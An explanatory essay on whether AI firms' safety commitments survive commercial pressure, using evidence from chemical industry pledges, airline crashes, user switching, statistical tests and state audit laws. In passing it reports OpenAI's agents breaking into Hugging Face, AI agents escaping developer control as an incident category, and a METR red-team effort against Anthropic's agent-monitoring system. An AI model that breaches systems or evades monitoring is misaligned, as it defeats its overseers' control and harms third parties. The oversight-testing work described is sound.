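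The main difficulty is that companies chose whether to join. If members had harder problems to fix, they might have improved even more slowly without the program. The study also measured only emissions, while much of the code covered other areas, such as emergency planning and transport. The industry later said it had modernized the program and added mandatory security rules that outsiders verify, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Lenox told the newspaper that the industry as a whole had been getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

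Responsible Care can't show what firms do after they win trust, since the chemical industry was trying to regain it. It does show that a firm may sign up for the reputation without doing the promised safety work, if every signatory gets the same reputation and nobody checks. AI companies' joint pledges to governments carry the same risk. But AI firms sell under their own names and compete partly on reputation, so a careful one has more reason to distinguish itself than a maker of industrial solvents does.

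### Airlines after a crash

Studies of airline crashes have measured what an accident costs a firm that people trust with their lives. Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, studied 56 crashes between 1964 and 1987, 34 due to pilot error and 22 that were not the airline's fault. Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying?*, reports that after a crash due to pilot error, the airline's shares fell by about 1.6% in one day and 2.3% in two, a loss of $22 million to $31 million in 1990 dollars. Higher insurance costs explained between a third and a half of the loss. When the airline was not at fault, the fall was about half as large, but Mitchell and Maloney concluded that the market didn't penalize such airlines.

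If they are right, investors can tell carelessness from bad luck and punish only carelessness, as a commitment to safety requires. But Rose points out that both estimates are too imprecise to rule out that investors reacted the same way to all the crashes. Official investigations also take months, so investors had to guess the cause in those first two days. Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, object that share prices move after crashes because traders hold airline stocks for the short term, and that the losses give airlines no direct reason to be safer.

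Customers may come back after a safety failure much sooner than the reputation model described earlier assumed. After a DC-10 airliner crashed at Sioux City in 1989, about a third of the travelers who would normally have booked a DC-10 in the next two weeks avoided it. Within eight weeks, the plane's share of bookings was back to within 10% of its earlier level.

In research on 35 airlines between 1957 and 1986, Rose found that an airline whose operating margin was five percentage points higher had about 5% fewer accidents the following year, and more than 15% fewer fatal ones. The link between margins and accidents was strongest among small and medium-sized airlines and may not have existed among the largest. Rose suggests this is because large airlines can borrow more easily, the public knows more about their safety, and inspectors may watch them more closely.

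Airlines provide some of the best evidence from any industry that a shortage of money can weaken safety, and that the effect fades when a firm becomes large and closely watched. The government sets minimum standards for every airline and can ground an unsafe plane. AI firms have had far more freedom to decide how safe to be, so a shortage of money could affect their safeguards more. But an AI firm that loses billions of dollars and still finds investors isn't short of money in the way a small airline is.

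### Whether AI firms have won the public's trust

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) found that 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, as did 55% of the AI experts it surveyed. A Gallup and Bentley University survey that year asked about businesses in general and found that 31% of Americans trusted them at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, up from 21% in 2023.

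People also use AI without trusting it. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About 66% used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it.

The three surveys used different questions, and all came before ChatGPT had ads and before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Opinion may have moved in either direction since, but AI firms are unlikely to have become widely trusted. Trust would have had to rise sharply in 2026, when they faced lawsuits and a federal inquiry.

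Some customers, such as banks and hospitals that chose Claude partly for its security, do trust particular firms, and a few years of good service may have made them more forgiving. The general public's trust in AI firms is closer to the middle of the Bayes table than to the top, and a single incident does the most damage in the middle. OpenAI's stricter rules after the Hugging Face break-in fit what the theory predicts for a firm in that position, but they are weak evidence of how OpenAI would respond to a similar incident after ten good years.

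Competition and the rising cost of a pause explain why AI companies have loosened their promises to pause better than complacency about a good reputation does, since the companies had little public trust to be complacent about. If the public does come to trust them, its willingness to forgive broken promises would put more pressure on commitments that the companies have already found hard to keep.

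### How hard it is to leave

Facebook's users stayed partly because their friends were there. An AI assistant works just as well for someone whose friends don't use it, so a competitor can win people one at a time. A subscriber can cancel at the end of the month, try several rivals for free, and export old conversations. The rise in Claude's daily users after its Super Bowl commercials suggests many people will at least try another assistant.

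Businesses can also switch suppliers, though it takes more work. A developer can often connect a program to a different model by changing a few lines of code, but then has to rewrite instructions and test everything again. In Menlo Ventures' July 2025 survey, 11% of businesses had changed suppliers in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. OpenAI's share of the enterprise market had fallen from about half to a quarter since the end of 2023. Its share could fall this far with so few businesses switching if many new customers, and much of the new spending, went to its rivals.

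People may stay with a product even when leaving is easy. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues asked Google users to choose a search engine, which raised Microsoft Bing's market share by only 1.1 percentage points. But when they paid people to use Bing for two weeks, a third of those who accepted preferred to keep it. Many people had apparently stayed with Google because they had never properly tried Bing. A chatbot preinstalled on a phone or in office software could keep its users for the same reason, even if its maker breaks its promises.

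Switching will probably become harder as assistants remember more about their users and do more for them. A person who has connected an assistant to her email, calendar and bank, and has spent a year correcting its mistakes, would have to redo much of that work to switch. If moving would take her ten hours and she values her time at $20 an hour, the firm could make its service up to $200 worse before she had a reason to leave.

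Lock-in also weakens a firm's incentive to keep a safeguard that customers can check. In the earlier example, a secure firm earned $100 million a year from being trusted. Losing that income for good would cost it $900 million in today's money, so it would drop the safeguard only for a one-time saving larger than that. If four fifths of the income came from customers who would stay anyway, a one-time saving of more than $180 million would be enough.

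## What evidence would show that a commitment will last

When a firm keeps its promises while its circumstances are stable, outsiders can't easily tell whether it believes in them, worries about its reputation or fears a regulator. They learn more when those circumstances change, because each motive would lead the firm to respond differently.

| Event | If commercial pressure weakens safeguards | If success funds and rewards safety | If only enforcement makes commitments last |
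| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stock listing | Rules loosen when growth disappoints shareholders | Safety budgets grow with the new money | Promises that someone can enforce hold, and others drift |
| Cash shortage | Testing and safety spending fall | Testing and safety spending fall | Voluntary safeguards go first |
| A rival's release | Testing gets shorter within weeks | Safeguards that customers value stay in place | Only legally required tests stay the same |
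| Start of advertising | Rules that limit ad revenue loosen as that revenue grows | Rules that users can check survive | Rules that a regulator polices survive |
| Loss of the main competitor | Safeguards get stronger | Budgets may grow, but safeguards that kept customers from leaving weaken | Little changes |

The loss of a main competitor is a much better test of the first two views than a cash shortage, which is a poor test because both views predict safety cuts. Without that competitor, the surviving firm can take more time over safety if competition was the problem, but it can neglect its safeguards if customers' freedom to leave was protecting them, as Srinivasan argues Facebook did once it had beaten its rivals. Frontier developers rarely leave the market, but rivals release models every few months, so researchers could instead compare how long a firm tested the models it finished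 just before and just after a rival's surprise release.

A listing brings in both money and impatient shareholders, so the timing of any change matters. Looser rules after a bad quarter would fit the first view, and larger safety budgets in the first few months would fit the second. Anthropic's first disappointing quarter as a listed company will therefore be more informative than the listing itself.

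### Conviction, reputation and compulsion

Outsiders can find out why a firm keeps a safeguard by asking who would notice if it disappeared. Customers would immediately notice ads in Claude, but no law forbids Anthropic to add them. The firm might keep its promise not to do so out of conviction or for its reputation, but not because anyone compels it. If only a government inspector can check a security rule, a firm will follow it strictly if it fears the inspector, but neglect it if it cares only about its reputation with customers.

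A firm's conviction about safety is easiest to identify in work that customers don't see and the law doesn't cover. One example is how hard its staff try to draw out a model's dangerous abilities before concluding that it has none. Other outsiders can't see this effort either, and the firm may try harder once it knows an auditor is watching. The auditor can partly get around this by reading test records and messages from before the firm agreed to the audit.

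A firm with sincere managers may also drop a hidden safeguard because it didn't work. In that case, the records should contain evidence that the safeguard failed and that the firm tried to replace it.

Public support for regulation is weaker evidence of conviction. In July 2026 Illinois enacted SB 315, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. OpenAI endorsed it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A firm that believes in audits would endorse the law, but so would one that wanted praise or expected the law to cost its rivals more. The audits don't become compulsory until 2028, so OpenAI would give stronger evidence by commissioning one before then and letting the auditor publish embarrassing findings.

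### Signs that outsiders could measure

No single measurement shows whether a commitment is weakening, and a firm can improve most of them without becoming safer.

| Sign | What would suggest weakening | How it can mislead | Who could collect it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy text | "Will" becomes "may", or a number disappears | Practice may not have changed with the wording | Researchers |
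| Safety's share of computing | It falls for several quarters | The firm may relabel work, or the amount may rise while the share falls | Auditors |
| Days of testing before release | Fewer days for equally capable models | Automation may speed up tests, or the firm may pad the schedule | Auditors, regulators |
| Safety objections overruled | Managers overrule more of them, or more serious ones | Staff may have stopped objecting | Staff, auditors |
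| Incidents the firm disclosed first | Outsiders discover a larger share | Outsiders may be looking harder | Regulators, researchers |
| Exceptions to safety rules | The firm grants more, especially near a launch | A looser rule needs fewer exceptions | Auditors, directors |

Policy text is the easiest evidence to collect. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of xAI's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had illustrated one danger threshold with AI progress at twice its 2020–2024 pace. Its next version referred only to "historical rates" and replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". Each change makes a breach harder to prove, but Stelling and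 colleagues point out that a company may simplify its public policy while strengthening what it does in private.

Counts of overruled objections need even more care. Suppose safety staff raise 20 objections one year and managers overrule five, then staff raise four the next year and managers overrule one. The number overruled has fallen by 80% and the share is still 25%, but staff may have given up objecting. An auditor would have to count the objections raised as well as those overruled, and ask staff why they raised fewer.

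A firm with good monitoring will find more incidents than a careless one, so a high count may be a good sign. An auditor can estimate how many the firm misses by searching independently. If the firm has recorded 40 incidents and the auditor finds 10, 6 of which are in the firm's records, the firm is probably catching about 60%. The true total would then be about 67. This assumes that the auditor is no more likely to find incidents the firm recorded than ones it missed. If obvious incidents are easier for both to find, the firm is missing more than estimated.

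### Comparing firms before and after a change

Suppose two firms each devote 8% of their computing to safety. One begins selling advertising, and a year later its share is 5%, while the other firm's is 7%. The first firm's share has fallen by three percentage points. But the second firm's fell by one point without any ads, perhaps because both firms had more customers to serve. Subtracting that shared decline leaves an estimated effect of two points:

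(5 − 8) − (7 − 8) = −2.

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It relies on the assumption that without ads, the first firm's share would also have fallen by one point. Nobody can observe whether that is true, but it is more believable if the two firms' shares had moved together for several years beforehand.

The estimate could be too large, because firms don't adopt advertising at random. If the first firm turned to ads because it was short of cash, and the shortage alone would have cut its safety share by 2.5 points, then advertising caused only half a point of its three-point fall. The estimate could also be too small. If the second firm cut its own safety share to keep up with the first firm's new revenue, then advertising caused both declines, and its full effect on the first firm would be three points.

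Measurement should start before a firm plans its ads, because managers may move computing away from safety during the planning. Safety's share of computing can also fall while the amount it receives rises, if the firm's total computing grows enough.

Published figures don't allow this comparison between OpenAI, which began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, and Anthropic, which shows none in Claude. Anthropic's published estimate covers a week in July, five months after ChatGPT's ads began, and OpenAI has published no comparable series. Only the companies' internal records could supply figures from before the ads.

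### Why six firms are too few

With only two firms, an ordinary fluctuation at either one could produce the whole difference between them. Adding more firms shows how much safety shares vary even when firms don't adopt advertising. Suppose there are six firms, and the only one that adopts advertising also has the largest fall in safety share.

A permutation test measures how surprising that result would be if advertising had no effect. In that case, each firm's share would have changed just as it did, whichever firm adopted ads. If each firm was equally likely to be the adopter, the chance that the adopter would be the firm with the largest fall was 1 in 6. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme when there is no effect, is therefore about 17%.

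Lei and Sudijono (2024), in *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests*, explain that when one of *N* units changes, the p-value can only be 1/*N*, 2/*N* and so on. It can't be lower than 1/*N*, even if the adopter's safety share fell to zero. Researchers usually want a p-value of 5% or less before they call an effect statistically significant. That would take at least 20 firms, and there aren't 20 comparable frontier developers.

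The test would improve if more of the six firms adopted ads. With two adopters, the smallest possible p-value is 1/15, or 6.7%, because there are 15 ways to choose two firms out of six. With three adopters there are 20 ways, so the p-value could be as low as 1/20, or 5%, if those three firms had the three largest falls.

Even these figures assume that every firm was equally likely to adopt ads. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) warns that permutation tests need stronger assumptions about which units receive the treatment. If the firm with the largest fall was also the most short of cash, and so had a 50% chance of being the one to adopt ads, the p-value rises from 17% to 50%.

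More sophisticated methods don't remove the problem. Lei and Sudijono developed a test that leaves out two units at a time and gives finer p-values. But with six firms and a 5% threshold, it guarantees only that the rate of false alarms won't exceed 1 in 6. Weekly figures would measure each firm's safety share more precisely but wouldn't increase the number of firms. Some methods instead compare a change with the firm's own past, which works best with a long and stable history. Few AI firms have one, since their computing power can multiply within a year.

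Standard methods designed for large samples can be badly wrong here. In *Inference with few treated units*, Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025) simulated one treated unit and 100 untreated ones, with no real effect. A common test that should have given a false alarm 5% of the time gave one 84% of the time. With a single treated unit, the test cannot estimate how much such units vary by chance, and it counts that variation as zero. Alvarez and his coauthors advise researchers to state the extra assumptions their chosen method needs.

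A large p-value wouldn't show that advertising is harmless, either. A test that can never detect an effect can't rule one out.

### Fixing the test before the result

Both sides can learn something from even a few events if they commit to forecasts beforehand. Suppose that for each of the next five releases by a firm's rivals, those who worry about commercial pressure give a 70% chance that the firm will shorten its testing afterward, and their opponents give 30%. Each time the firm shortens its testing, the odds that the first group is right rise by a factor of 70/30, and each time it doesn't, they fall by the same factor. If the firm shortens its testing after four of the five releases, even odds become about 13 to 1.

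That calculation treats the five decisions as independent, but the same managers may make all of them for the same reason, so the evidence would be weaker than calculated. Each side also has to publish its forecasts before the first release. Otherwise it could choose probabilities to fit what had already happened.

Both sides must also agree in advance on what counts as weakening. One test, suggested earlier, is whether the new rule allows a release that the old one would have stopped. To apply it fairly, researchers could show experts the old and new clauses, without naming the firm or saying which came first, and ask which would stop more releases. Experts who follow the industry might recognize a famous clause, but most revisions are obscure enough for this to work.

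Firms could make the judgment easier by writing commitments that outsiders can check. Wang and colleagues, who had to turn vague pledges into yes-or-no questions to score firms, recommend that a commitment specify its goal and the evidence that would show the firm has met it. They also suggest that the firm publicly report what it has done six months later. OpenAI's 20% promise would have been much easier to judge if the company had stated how many chip-hours it would provide each year, for what research, and who would confirm the total.

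A firm's change log should explain each revision, for example by giving the reason, the supporting evidence and the name of the person who approved it. Most usefully, the firm could state whether the old rule would have delayed any model it was developing at the time. California already requires firms to publish a justification for each material change, and Illinois will from 2028, but a firm can satisfy either law with a general explanation.

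Commitments with dates are especially useful because a firm can't indefinitely put off showing whether it will keep them. Anthropic has said it will resume pretraining in January 2027 if it is satisfied with its security and alignment work. Observers could ask now what would satisfy it, then compare the answer with what it reports when training begins. If a rival releases a much stronger model in December, Anthropic will be more tempted to lower that standard, so the comparison will be a better test of its commitment.

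OpenAI's four-year commitment of computing power to superalignment ends in July 2027. Before then, researchers should settle which teams' work counts toward it and how much computing power the company had "secured" in July 2023. After the deadline, OpenAI would have an obvious interest in choosing the definitions that made it look best.

### Who can see what

Regulators already receive some of this evidence. *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI, normally every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. Illinois SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), requires reports within 72 hours after a developer has good reason to believe an incident has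 occurred.

The public sees much less, because both states exempt these reports from public-records requests, and their annual summaries of incidents must be anonymous and aggregated. A researcher could learn that developers reported nine incidents, but not whether one company was responsible for eight of them. The definition of an incident is also narrow, since many cases of an AI escaping its developer's control count only if someone dies or is injured.

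From 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor will see unredacted documents, and will describe and explain any material departures from the law's requirements. The developer must then publish a redacted version of the report. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that California and New York have no such requirement.

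These audits will test whether a developer follows its framework, which is the most direct evidence of durability that any of the three states requires. But the developer writes the framework, so an auditor could truthfully report full compliance with a much weaker policy than last year's. The law also doesn't require developers to report the share of computing used for safety, the number of testing days or the objections that were overruled.

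An auditor with broader access could collect all of this evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors see how a company allocates its computing power, read its governance records and interview its staff. Auditors would review the company regularly, and again after a major release or a serious incident. Each finding would expire under set conditions, so that a company couldn't keep citing a favorable audit after replacing the audited system.

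Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, propose going further by placing evaluators inside the company permanently, with access like that of its own safety staff and public reports at least every quarter. There have been two short trials. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, and METR found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, but they couldn't question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data.

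Both trials tested how well a company controlled its AI agents. To test whether a commitment lasts, evaluators would have to stay long enough to see a launch deadline or a bad quarter, and attend the meetings where managers decide what to give up. Charnock and colleagues suggest that embedded evaluators could eventually check whether companies keep promises to slow down.

Employees can supply what the records leave out, such as an objection that a manager discouraged someone from writing down. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois's law imposes stronger duties on internal whistleblowing than California's. Investors have less access than employees but can ask questions that executives find hard to ignore. A large shareholder could ask Anthropic to publish its safety share every quarter, using the same definition each time, and treat a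 refusal as evidence. Outside researchers can compare policy texts and test released models without permission.

### The case against disclosure

Publishing some safety details would help people cause harm. A detailed account of how a company protects its model weights would help a thief, and a list of dangerous requests that a filter misses would help people get around the filter. Incident reports can reveal a weakness before the company has fixed it. Brundage and colleagues, who want far more scrutiny, accept that many safety details should stay confidential.

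Companies also have ordinary commercial secrets. Rivals could work out how much a firm was spending on its next model from a breakdown of its computing use, and its launch schedule from the number of days between training and release. A listed company also worries that investors or their lawyers will use a candid internal warning against it.

Requiring companies to publish evidence can make it less reliable. If a company had to publish every objection that its managers overruled, managers might ask staff to raise concerns in conversation instead. The official count would then fall while safety got worse. A company that recorded disagreements honestly would look more reckless than one that kept no records. This is a better argument against publishing raw counts than trade secrecy, because it applies even if the records contain nothing of commercial value.

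None of these concerns justifies keeping the records from a trustworthy auditor. The auditor can read the internal objections in private and publish a conclusion, such as whether managers answered the serious ones before release. The firm could publish safety's share of computing as a range, perhaps three months late, so that rivals would learn little about its current plans. Charnock and colleagues also suggest supervising evaluators, limiting what they can take out of the building and making them wait before working for a competitor. Nuclear plants, banks and meat producers already accept inspectors on their premises.

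Redaction is easier to abuse. California and Illinois let a developer remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, provided it describes the kind of information removed and explains why. Charnock and colleagues propose that the evaluator keep control of the report and say whether a redaction affects the report's conclusions. None of the 12 company frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

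Auditors may become too friendly with the companies that pay them. Brundage and colleagues recommend standardizing contracts, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and looking for other ways to fund audits. They also rank audits on four levels by how much an auditor has to take on trust. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and in January 2026 they judged that audits at the top two levels weren't yet feasible.
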